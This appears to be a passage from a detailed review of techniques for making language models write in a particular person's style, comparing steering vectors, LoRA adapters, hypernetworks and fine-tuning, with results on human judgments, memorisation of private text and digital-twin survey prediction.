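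| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.375 | 0.296 |
| Chosen for each text | 0.480 | 0.303 | 0.694 |

The first style score peaks at about 0.5, but the second keeps rising as the text loses its meaning. Scalena and colleagues found something similar at extreme strengths, where their classifier labelled nearly all the output in some languages as human translation, although most of it was nonsense. A high style score therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is readable.

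In the main tests, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B rewrote one person's Reddit posts, tweets or longer pieces in another person's style. Simple prompting, with a sample and an instruction to imitate it, had the highest style scores on nearly every measure, but it got them by copying the sample. With Llama on Reddit posts, prompting scored 0.849 on the second style measure, against 0.656 for A3S, but its overlap with the sample's wording was 0.591, against 0.039. Its output was also 23 times as long as the text it was supposed to rewrite. Gemini also copied when imitating Amazon reviewers, though it copied single sentences.

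Tran and colleagues also compared A3S with TinyStyler, another group's small model trained to write from authorship embeddings. People read 70 Reddit examples and made 210 judgments about which output was closer to the target style. They chose A3S in 114 and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on the full test set, A3S won 71% of the comparisons for Reddit posts, 81% for tweets and 94% for longer writing, excluding ties. The Reddit result is the most impressive of the three because TinyStyler was trained on Reddit data. However, the human judges saw only the shortest examples, and choosing the closer of two imitations doesn't show that either would pass as the real person's writing.

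One of the paper's examples shows how badly steering can exaggerate. The original post called the footballer Marco Verratti "practically untouchable". The target's sample was mostly in lower case, with a few bursts of capitals. A3S produced "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!" Like a skill file, a vector can evidently turn a tendency into a rule, and this one also added misspellings that the person never made.

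### Five axes for every author

*LiteraryBigFive* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five directions for all authors: classicism, ornateness, narrativity, emotionality and analyticity. It builds each direction from passages in classic books that are strong in that quality, such as *Robinson Crusoe* and *The Call of the Wild* for narrativity, and from GPT-4's neutral rewrites of those passages.

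At first the five axes pointed in almost the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. They mostly captured the difference between literary prose and a neutral rewrite. The researchers separated out this common part, which reduced the average similarity to 0.27. StyleVector's contrast with GPT-3.5 has the same problem, because much of what subtraction captures is common to many authors.

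To place a new author, the software measures how far ten sample passages lie along each axis and averages the results. It then steers by the remaining gap. For each token and each axis,

$$\alpha_t = \lambda\rho\,(s_{\text{target}} - s_t)$$

where *s*ₜ is the current position on the axis, *s*_target is the author's position, ρ is the typical size of the shift along that axis, and λ is the overall strength. A passage that is already ornate enough gets little extra push towards ornateness. Replacing this with a fixed strength lowered GPT-4's average rating of the output from 69.6 to 66.6 out of 100.

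The test was to restore the style of neutralised passages from books by Edmund Burke, George Orwell, Robert Louis Stevenson and Jane Austen. Two human annotators gave LiteraryBigFive an average of 59 out of 100 for closeness to the author, and gave the best other method 54. This comparison is less informative than it looks because most of the other methods, including a LoRA adapter, had learned from the classic books used to build the axes rather than from the target author. A vector made from Austen's own writing might have done better.

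People can interpret the axes, which is one clear advantage they have over an ordinary vector. An operator can see that a text scores high for classicism and turn that quality down without affecting the others. Raising classicism in a passage based on Burke changed "caused resentment" to "brought an odium".

Five numbers are probably too few to single out a person, though. The researchers placed six more authors on the axes, using scales from 0 to 100:

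| Axis | Ernest Hemingway, *The Old Man and the Sea* | Kazuo Ishiguro, *Never Let Me Go* | William Faulkner, *The Sound and the Fury* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classicism | 24.0 | 24.3 | 23.9 |
| Ornateness | 51.0 | 48.7 | 55.6 |
| Narrativity | 45.4 | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| Emotionality | 81.1 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| Analyticity | 65.1 | 66.7 | 53.8 |

Hemingway and Ishiguro are less than five points apart on every axis, yet few readers would confuse Hemingway's third-person account of an old fisherman's struggle with a marlin with the hesitant memories of boarding school told by Ishiguro's carer. Subject matter explains part of the difference, but the narrators also sound different. Aiming only for these coordinates would therefore do little to determine which of the two styles a control produces.

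Five axes with ten recognisable levels each would give 100,000 combinations, but they would distinguish fewer people than that, because authors aren't spread evenly across the axes and an author's own passages vary. A single scale separated Hague's columns from Moore's only because the analysis had just two writers to choose between. The axes are also a poor fit for the office worker, because they measure qualities that critics notice in literature and don't measure habits such as leaving out the greeting or writing "thx".

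### The limits of a fixed shift

Steering requires access to the model's activations, which commercial chat assistants don't give their users. The vector is also specific to one model. Another model has different layers and activations, so its user would have to extract a new vector from the texts, whereas a skill file can be moved between models as it is.

All these experiments used models with between two and nine billion weights, and mostly English text. It isn't clear that the benefits would carry over to larger models. In the translation study, feature steering outperformed 20 examples in the prompt most clearly on the smallest model, and the two methods were about level on the larger ones. Scalena and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of examples, which would leave less for steering to add.

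A more basic limit is that an ordinary steering vector is constant. The software adds the same numbers throughout each sentence, whether the model is writing a joke or a letter of condolence. Later layers can respond differently to the same shift, so its visible effect varies. But the vector doesn't encode that a cheerful sign-off belongs at the end of a message, or that a particular message shouldn't have one. LiteraryBigFive adjusts the size of the shift as the text develops, but keeps the target coordinates fixed.

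This may not matter much for the columnist, who writes one kind of text for one audience, but it matters more for the office worker. Suppose their messages to a close colleague are chattier than the neutral text, a difference of (2, 0, 0), and their messages to a manager are more clipped, a difference of (−2, 0, 0). With equal numbers of each, the average is (0, 0, 0) and the vector does nothing. In a less extreme case, the vector would produce a manner between the two that neither reader would recognise.

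Someone could make a separate vector for each relationship, but each would be based on fewer messages, and they would have to choose the right one every time. The StyleVector paper acknowledges that its benchmarks can't test this, because each user's past texts come from a single kind of writing.

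## Capturing a voice in the model's weights

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effect can vary with what the model is writing, unlike that of a constant steering vector. It takes more computation than extracting a vector, because the software must process the person's texts repeatedly and adjust the weights after each batch. It also requires pairing each text with a task that the text answers, and finished prose doesn't come with one.

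### Making training pairs from finished prose

To fine-tune a model on the columnist's 300 columns, someone has to invent a request that each column might have answered, because the archive contains only the columns. Popp and colleagues had a small model turn each scientific paper into an outline, then used the outline as the request and the paper's real abstract as the answer. In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) worked one sentence at a time. They used a paraphrasing program to rewrite each sentence in neutral wording, and trained the model to turn the neutral sentence back into the original.

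Suppose the columnist wrote "The 8.15 was late again, naturally" and the paraphrase is "The 8.15 train was delayed again". The model receives the paraphrase and predicts the original one word at a time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the paraphrase, *y*ₜ is the columnist's word at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave that word based on the words before it. If the model first gives "naturally" a probability of 0.02, that word adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.4, it adds 0.9. The model can copy "8.15" from the paraphrase, so training has little to improve there. The sarcastic afterthought isn't in the paraphrase, so the model can only predict it by learning the columnist's habit.

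The formula doesn't refer to style, though. The loss falls whenever the actual text becomes more probable, including when the model memorises a fact that the request left out. An outline leaves out much more than a paraphrase does, so a model trained on outlines is more likely to learn the columnist's favourite examples as well as the style. The loss also doesn't reward a sentence that the columnist could easily have written but didn't.

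### What a LoRA adapter stores

Fine-tuning every weight in Qwen3-4B would produce a second copy of the model, about 8 gigabytes for each person. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and stores a compact change to some of them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*W* is a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. *A* is a short, wide table and *B* is a tall, narrow one. Their product, *BA*, has the same shape as *W*. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *B* starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. In practice, the software also multiplies *BA* by a fixed scale.

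The number of rows in *A* is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, *A* condenses the incoming list to eight numbers and *B* expands them into a change in the output. The change therefore depends on the input, as it must for the office worker, whose chatty messages to a colleague and clipped ones to a manager cancelled out in a steering vector. Suppose the third number in the model's activations is 1 for a message to the colleague and −1 for one to the manager. A rank-1 adapter with *A* = (0, 0, 1) and *B* = (2, 0, 0) would then add (2, 0, 0) for the colleague and (−2, 0, 0) for the manager. Training could find such a rule only if the examples showed who each message was for.

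Popp and colleagues used rank-8 adapters on two tables in a layer, the query and value tables. These belong to the attention mechanism, which draws information from earlier words. Each adapted table needs *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) numbers, where *r* is the rank and the *d*s are the lengths of the incoming and outgoing lists:

- The query table turns 2,560 numbers into 4,096, so its adapter has 8 × (2,560 + 4,096) = 53,248.
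- The value table turns 2,560 numbers into 1,024, so its adapter has 8 × (2,560 + 1,024) = 28,672.

That makes 81,920 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, the possible controls for Qwen3-4B compare as follows:

| Control | Numbers | File size |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, three layers | 7,680 | 15 kilobytes |
| Rank-8 adapter, three layers | 245,760 | 0.5 megabytes |
| Rank-8 adapter, all 36 layers | 2,949,120 | 5.9 megabytes |

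The full adapter is 384 times the size of the vector but less than a thousandth the size of the model. It is about three times as large as the columnist's 300 columns in plain text.

An adapter can be used to make a steering vector. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) ran the same texts through a model with and without an adapter and made a vector from the difference in activations. Because the texts are identical, nobody has to write neutral versions. They tested this on formality, complexity and toxicity, so it is not yet clear whether the vector would preserve an individual's style.

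### One adapter per person

The most direct approach is to train a separate adapter on each person's texts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, found that this took about 20 seconds per user with a seven-billion-parameter model. On a score for word overlap with what the user actually wrote, headlines improved from 0.121 to 0.167, but rewritten tweets fell from 0.376 to 0.353. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, first trained a different model on the task using other people's data, and found that individual adapters then raised the tweet score from 0.520 to 0.564. A few dozen short texts may be too few to teach a model both the task and the person's voice.

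Sui and colleagues also tested how much of such an adapter is specific to its user. Each adapter had 4.19 million numbers. They took 32 directions from one group of users' adapters and found that 54% to 68% of the change in other users' adapters lay along them. Less than 1% would have lain along 32 random directions. More than half of what these adapters stored was therefore common to many users, as with the style vectors that mostly separated human prose from a machine's.

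LINEUP keeps what users have in common in a shared bank and trains only eight numbers (16 bytes) for each new user. It outperformed individual adapters on all 12 scores across six tasks. For 1,024 users it would need about 151 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for separate adapters. These results don't show that a written voice fits into eight numbers, because the system also uses the user's past texts when it chooses from the bank, and several of the tasks, such as tagging films and predicting star ratings, don't involve prose style.

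### Adapters without training on the person

A hypernetwork takes some of a person's texts and outputs the numbers in *A* and *B*, which removes the need to train on each person. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Google that can run on a phone. The phone's existing language model turns a user's examples into an embedding, and a set of small networks turns the embedding into an adapter.

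The hypernetwork is trained beforehand on texts by many other people. The software splits each person's texts into two sets. The hypernetwork makes an adapter from the first set, and the language model uses that adapter to predict the second. Training uses the prediction loss to update only the hypernetwork. Copying sentences from the first set wouldn't help much, because the loss is measured on the second.

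Tan and colleagues' hypernetwork took 0.57 seconds per user after about seven and a half hours of initial training. On writing tasks with users unlike those in its training data, it raised the average word-overlap score from 0.294 to 0.326. The score was still 0.304 with random user profiles and 0.307 with shuffled ones, so roughly 30 to 40 percent of the improvement didn't depend on having the right person's profile.

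In Augenstein and colleagues' tests, hypernetwork adapters matched or beat prompting and individually trained adapters at writing Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and academic paper titles. In nearly every test on reviews and Reddit posts, they scored better than a single shared adapter for more than three-quarters of users. The researchers expect the method to fail for people whose habits are unlike anyone's in the training data, and think only individual training would help such people much. Tan and colleagues' hypernetwork did about as well on unusual users as on typical ones, which is more encouraging. But they selected the unusual users by the content of their profiles, which may not reflect how unusual their prose was, so the method could still work poorly for a columnist famous for an odd style.

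Shin and colleagues' HyperStyler makes a different adapter for each sentence it rewrites. It takes ten sentences by the target author and gives more weight to those it estimates best suit the content. Someone could store the ten sentences' embeddings as the control, and the office worker's jokes wouldn't have to be averaged with their apologies. On Reddit posts, HyperStyler scored 0.152 for movement towards the target author's style, where 1 would be a complete match. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.117 when prompted. Both scores are low.

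### Prompts, vectors and adapters on the same task

Popp and colleagues compared prompts, vectors and adapters as ways to make a model write a scientific abstract in the style of the paper's first author. They used 1,232 papers on AI and machine learning by 203 authors, all from 2022 or earlier, so that no modern chatbot could have written the originals. Qwen3-4B wrote one new abstract for each author from an outline. A second test used 328 authors who were not in the training data.

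The six methods differ in how they use three of the author's other abstracts:

- **No author information:** the model receives only the outline.
- **Prompt:** the three abstracts go into the prompt.
- **Shared adapter:** the abstracts go into the prompt, and the model also has one rank-8 adapter trained on all 203 authors.
- **Extracted vector:** the researchers subtract activations for the model's own neutral abstracts, and steer at layers 18 to 20.
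- **Predicted vector:** a trained network turns the three abstracts into a vector for each of the 36 layers.
- **Predicted adapter:** a hypernetwork turns them into rank-8 adapters for layers 18 to 20.

A program then guessed the author of each result by finding the most similar abstracts in a collection of known ones. It was right for 53.2% of the authors' real abstracts, which is effectively the ceiling. It was also right for 31.0% of the abstracts written with no author information, though random guessing would have managed 0.5%. Researchers return to the same subjects, so the outline alone often gave the author away. This content-only level is the content confound expressed as a number, and only accuracy above it can count as evidence of style. The share of the available range that a method recovers is

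$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 31.0}{53.2 - 31.0}$$

For the predicted adapter, at 36.5%, this gives 5.5 / 22.2, or about 25%. The corresponding limits for the unseen authors are 22.9% and 41.5%.

The researchers measured quality by having another model, GPT-OSS-20B, choose between each generated abstract and the author's real one. The preference rate is how often it chose the generated one. All figures are percentages:

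| Method | Style accuracy, seen | Share of range | Preference rate | Style accuracy, unseen | Share of range | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0 | 0 | 97.9 | 22.9 | 0 | 97.4 |
| Prompt | 28.1 | −13 | 91.5 | 18.3 | −25 | 90.2 |
| Shared adapter | 49.8 | 85 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 78 | 39.0 |
| Extracted vector | 34.5 | 16 | 94.3 | 26.2 | 18 | 95.1 |
| Predicted vector | 35.0 | 18 | 89.6 | 28.4 | 30 | 87.5 |
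| Predicted adapter | 36.5 | 25 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 46 | 95.5 |

The shared adapter came closest to the authors' styles by a wide margin, but Popp and colleagues found its abstracts repetitive and often not fluent. They consider the predicted adapter the best compromise, though its lead is small. Among the 203 seen authors, the program correctly attributed 74 of its abstracts, compared with 71 for the predicted vector, 70 for the extracted vector and 63 with no author information. When the researchers also limited the predicted vector to layers 18 to 20, its style accuracy was 34.0% and its preference rate 97.5%, so neither method was better on both measures.

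The preference rate is also an awkward measure of imitation, because a perfect copy of the author's writing would be preferred to the author's own abstract only about half the time. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that the 97.9% rate for abstracts with no author information mostly reflects the judge's preference for machine prose. Some of the shared adapter's drop from that rate may therefore come from sounding more like a person. But 38% is still lower than a perfect copy would get, and the repetition is a real fault.

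The results were more worrying for a reusable control when the topic changed. The researchers used the shared adapter to write up other people's papers in a target author's style, and the program attributed only 0.3% of these write-ups to the target. Either the style didn't carry over to new subjects or the program couldn't recognise it there, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### Different vectors with the same effect

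The extracted and predicted vectors did almost equally well but pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between −0.03 and −0.05 at the three layers compared. The vectors were roughly similar in size, but the extracted ones were concentrated in relatively few of the 2,560 numbers, while the predicted ones were spread across nearly all of them.

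Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can produce the same result, so there is no need to find a single correct direction for an author. However, both kinds of vector may mostly have made the text more like human writing in general, a possibility that StyleVector also raised. The study has no control that would rule this out. One check would be to make two vectors from different abstracts by the same author and see whether they resemble each other more than vectors from different authors do.

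Extracted vectors scored 36.0% on development data when applied at layers 18 to 20, but only 2.5% when applied at all 36 layers. Each was about a third as large as the activations it changed, so the shifts probably added up to far too much by the later layers. The predicted vectors still scored 35.0% at all 36 layers. The network that predicted them had learned a suitable size for each layer, while the extracted vectors all used the same strength.

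Popp and colleagues also used a shared adapter as their baseline because each author had only about five abstracts to train on, so the study doesn't show what an adapter trained on 300 columns could do. Other researchers have had much stronger results from fine-tuning models on authors' complete works. Popp and colleagues tested only one model, in one field and in English. Their manuscript is unfinished, with placeholders for the range of steering strengths tried, the exact point where the vectors enter each layer and the tokens used for averaging. It also mentions confidence intervals that are missing from the results table.

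### Private text inside an adapter

An adapter trained on someone's emails may store some of the emails themselves. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this capacity by training adapters on random sequences of tokens. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict random tokens, so any improvement must come from memorization. On a very small model, adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. The researchers estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes of random data, which is five times the size of the columnist's whole corpus.

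The rank-8 adapter counted earlier would hold less, because it changes only attention tables. The researchers measured between 0.53 and 2.03 bits per number for adapters of that kind, or roughly 0.2 to 0.75 megabytes in total. Even the lower figure equals more than 30,000 words of plain text, and ordinary prose takes less room than random data.

In a more realistic test, they hid random eight-digit numbers in the training data for a question-answering task. Each number carried 26.4 bits of information. An adapter stored 4.5 of those bits when the number appeared once in the data, and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. The model would have about one chance in four million of producing the right number after one appearance, and around one in six after 16. A phone number in the office worker's email signature could appear thousands of times. A password sent once is probably safer, though a model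 could learn part of it.

These figures describe what an adapter stores, which may be more than anyone can extract from it. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned with LoRA copied almost no training text, and much less than fully fine-tuned models did. But *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning made personal information easier to extract. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation rose with an adapter's rank before levelling off. Some extracted text may also come from outside the personal corpus. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that fine-tuning on one author can make a model reproduce books by other authors that it memorised in pre-training.

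An adapter produced by a hypernetwork should be less likely to reproduce the author's text verbatim. Popp and colleagues' hypernetwork reduces the three abstracts to 128 numbers before it produces any weights, so the adapter can't contain more about the author than those numbers do. They take up a few hundred bytes, which is too little to hold three abstracts but enough to hold a few personal facts. In their hypernetwork study, Tan and colleagues warn that someone could reverse-engineer an adapter to infer sensitive information about its user, and they recommend protecting the file.

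## What counts as a faithful copy

Researchers have measured likeness in several ways, and a copy can do well on one measure and badly on another. Calling a copy faithful might mean any of four things:

- A style metric, such as an authorship embedding, places the text close to the author's known writing.
- Strangers who compare the text with the author's writing find it close.
- People who already know the author, or know the author's work well, accept the text as genuine.
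- The text says what the author would have said.

The nonsense that Scalena and colleagues' classifier labelled as human translation wouldn't have satisfied any reader. A control for the columnist might produce a column against a railway line that the columnist has spent years defending. Strangers comparing it with two old columns could find it a good likeness, but a regular reader would object at once. The office worker's control might produce a message that has every "thx" right and convinces a close colleague, but accepts weekend work that the office worker always turns down. Conversely, a chat assistant could refuse the work just as the office worker would, but in prose that sounds nothing like them.

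### Fine-tuned models against trained writers

The most detailed evidence about strangers comes from a comparison of AI models with human imitators. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage. They used the summary to write their own version of the passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

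GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples. All three are from 2024, so current models may do better from a prompt.

For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the passage that the imitators had to recreate. Each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, which GPT-4o corrected for grammar and inconsistencies. If a draft copied the original or omitted part of the content, the researchers generated another.

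Readers saw one human excerpt and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation that was closer to it. To judge quality, they saw only the two imitations. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain. The table gives results from the 2026 version of the study, with the three prompted models averaged:

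| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: times chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Experts made 270 style comparisons involving fine-tuned models and chose the AI excerpt in 200 of them. The odds of choosing the AI excerpt were therefore 200 to 70, or 2.86, and the odds of choosing the human one were 70 to 200, or 0.35. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

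$$\text{OR} = \frac{200/70}{70/200} \approx 8.16$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no preference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that experts preferred the human writers. The ratio of 8.16 means that experts chose the AI excerpt a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. The ratio is larger because every vote for one excerpt is also a vote against the other.

Fine-tuning still reversed the experts' verdict. They had clearly preferred the human imitations to the prompted ones, especially to Gemini's, which they chose for style only 17% of the time. General readers had been evenly split on the style of the prompted excerpts, but this is weak evidence that those excerpts matched the human ones, because the readers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on this question was only 0.10, against 0.58 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected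 by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### What the readers' choice establishes

The fine-tuned models beat other imitators, but nobody compared their output with the authors' own writing. A reader who chooses the closer of two imitations may still think that neither would pass as the author's work. The comparison was also uneven, because the models had trained on an author's complete books while the human writers received 20 passages, though some may already have known the books.

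The experts here were trained in writing, but they didn't need to know a particular author's work because they had a real passage in front of them.

Some of the models' improvement may have little to do with the individual author. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the experts disliked prompted excerpts that an AI-text detector scored as machine-like, and that clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. After fine-tuning, the clichés' contribution was too small to distinguish from zero. The fine-tuned text could therefore have seemed closer to Atwood partly because it seemed less like a chatbot's. The study didn't include a model fine-tuned on a different novelist, which would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the target author. The same doubt applies to steering vectors.

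The detector results fit this explanation. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one excerpt in 30). GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. These figures measure how machine-like a text seems, so a text could pass both detectors without resembling the author.

Readers can also mistake an author's subject matter for style. One expert praised the fine-tuned imitation of Junot Díaz for phrases that included "fukú", the name of a curse central to an earlier Díaz novel. The word doesn't appear in the passage the model was recreating. This is the content confound in a human reader, but it is hard to call the reader wrong because a favourite word is part of both subject and style.

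An imitation can match an author's style and still get the content wrong, as happened with a passage from Han Kang's *The White Book* in which a mother alone in a cold house begs her newborn baby to live. Readers judged the fine-tuned version closer to Han's style in 69 of 72 comparisons. But in that version the mother asks the baby to "become my son", and the baby in the book is a girl. The model apparently guessed the baby's sex because the summary didn't give it. A reader comparing two short excerpts would have no reason to notice the error unless they knew the book.

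### The author who was hardest to copy

In the style comparisons, readers chose the AI excerpt more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors. The exception was Tony Tulathimutte, a satirical novelist whose prose is full of internet slang and obscenity. Readers found the AI excerpt closer to his style in only 13 of 72 comparisons, but thought it better written in 40 of 72.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that some highly individual voices are hard to imitate. That may be right, but each author's result depends on a single AI excerpt, so a second attempt could have gone differently. Gupta and Ishihara found no such pattern among Amazon reviewers.

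Tulathimutte also had the smallest training set, at 0.89 million tokens, while Orhan Pamuk had the largest, at 10.9 million. But across all 30 authors, the amount of training text made no detectable difference to how often readers chose the AI excerpt for style. Each extra million tokens went with a rise of 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about two points to a rise of about four.

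These totals probably overstate how much each author had written. Tulathimutte has published two books, which would come to little more than 200,000 tokens at the study's estimate of 50,000 to 80,000 words for a typical book. His total of 0.89 million seems to count the descriptions and every training pass. The researchers made three passes over most authors' books but only one over those of Atwood, Rushdie, Kazuo Ishiguro and Haruki Murakami, so the comparison mixes how much an author wrote with how often the model was trained on it.

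It is also weak evidence about unknown writers. GPT-4o had probably been trained on a good deal of text by or about these authors before fine-tuning, which may have drawn out patterns already in the weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that fine-tuning can draw out whole passages of books in this way. If that happened here, two books could be enough for a prizewinning novelist, while the same number of words from an unknown person would teach the model much less.

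### What a copy costs

The researchers paid OpenAI $25 per million training tokens, and put the cost of generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, at $3:

$$\text{cost in dollars} = 25 \times \text{millions of training tokens} + 3$$

The median author required about 3.1 million tokens, which cost $77.88 to train on and brought the total to $80.88. The range was $25 to $276. At the rates the study's human writers charged, a book-length manuscript would cost $25,000. But the $80.88 covers only raw text. Someone would still have to plan the book, join hundreds of short passages and edit the result.

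The office worker's 5,000 messages contain about 200,000 words, or roughly 270,000 tokens. Three training passes would use 0.8 million tokens and cost $20. Each message also needs an invented request for the model to answer. Because the messages are so short, these requests could easily double the total to 1.6 million tokens and $40. The $3 for output would pay for 2,500 new messages of 40 words each. Training the control and writing those messages would cost between $23 and $43.

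Prices have since fallen at some companies, but the service the researchers used is closing. CostBench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI prices of $3 to $25 per million tokens as of June 2026, depending on the model. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an email that a customer quoted on the company's forum in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models, so a control stored there is temporary.

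Together AI, a competing service, charges between $0.48 and $8 per million tokens, according to CostBench, so training on the office worker's messages would cost between about 40 cents and $13. These prices are for models other than GPT-4o, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' results with GPT-4o don't show how well those models would imitate anyone. But the price of training is unlikely to stop many people from trying, and getting the messages would usually be harder than paying for it.

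### Readers who know the author's work

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether readers who knew the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing could tell his answers from a model's. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works and put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four answers from the model for each question, without selecting the best ones, and asked the readers to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

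The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, compared with 20% for guessing. Ordinary participants, who had to tell the same machine-written answers from those of a real philosopher, scored close to chance.

The experts' score can make the copy look better than it was. They chose Dennett's own answer 51% of the time and one of the model's answers 49% of the time, but the model had four answers to each question, so each got only about 12% of the votes on average. However, someone who wants a convincing text can generate several and pick the best, and on two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

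Some of GPT-3's answers in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* had Dennett's style but expressed views he wouldn't have endorsed. Experts could use such mistakes to reject an answer, whereas a reader who didn't know his views would have had to judge by the prose. The answers were also short, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the researchers don't regard the experiment as a Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person. A current model would probably make fewer philosophical errors than GPT-3.

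The judges in *IMPersona* personally knew the people being imitated, and the model that fooled them most often combined fine-tuning with a memory system. The memory system matters because a friend, unlike someone who knows only the person's books, can reject a message for getting a shared event wrong even if every sentence sounds right.

### Predicting what a person would say

Studies of digital twins test the content of an imitation almost independently of its style. In these studies, a digital twin is a language model that predicts how a particular person would answer survey questions. The answers are usually choices or numbers on a scale, so good prose can't make up for a wrong prediction.

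Early results looked strong. One group made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, reported 72% accuracy and 88% relative accuracy, which implies that participants matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

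Neither figure shows how much the model learned about the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The twins answered the same questions after reading everything their human counterparts had said earlier. The researchers then gave the model less information to see what difference it made:

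| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so 0.748 on a seven-point scale means an average error of about 1.5 points. Compared with a few facts such as age, religion and political party, answers to more than 500 questions improved accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the score came from knowing how people in general answer, much as an outline alone was often enough to identify the author of a scientific abstract.

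The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. Full information helped more on this measure, but the correlation was still weak at 0.197. The interview study had reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person's answers across different questions. A twin can score well that way without any information about the individual. If nearly everyone agrees that friendship matters and few want their taxes doubled, a twin that gives the majority's answers will get most of the pattern right.

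Peng and colleagues also found that the twins varied less than the real people and relied on stereotypes. This suggests that a control may replace the office worker's opinions with those of a typical person of the same age and politics. The twins were made by prompting a model with survey answers, so fine-tuning or using a person's emails could still give better predictions.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes an experiment closer to persona capture, in which models used people's writing to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. Many predictions stayed near the population average or the model's own default. Such predictions could have a low average error because most people are close to average, so the researchers also checked people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4's results were the best evidence that a model could predict individuals' answers,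 but only for some traits.

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports a more favourable result for twins that answered survey questions on behalf of online workers. Their average error was 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, but this covers only the 51% of questions on which the model was more than 75% confident. The workers answered the rest. The model may have been most confident where nearly everyone gives the same answer, in which case guessing the usual answer might have done about as well. Still, passing uncertain questions back to the person is a sensible way to use an unreliable twin, and an email assistant could do the same before agreeing to anything.

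### From novels to private messages

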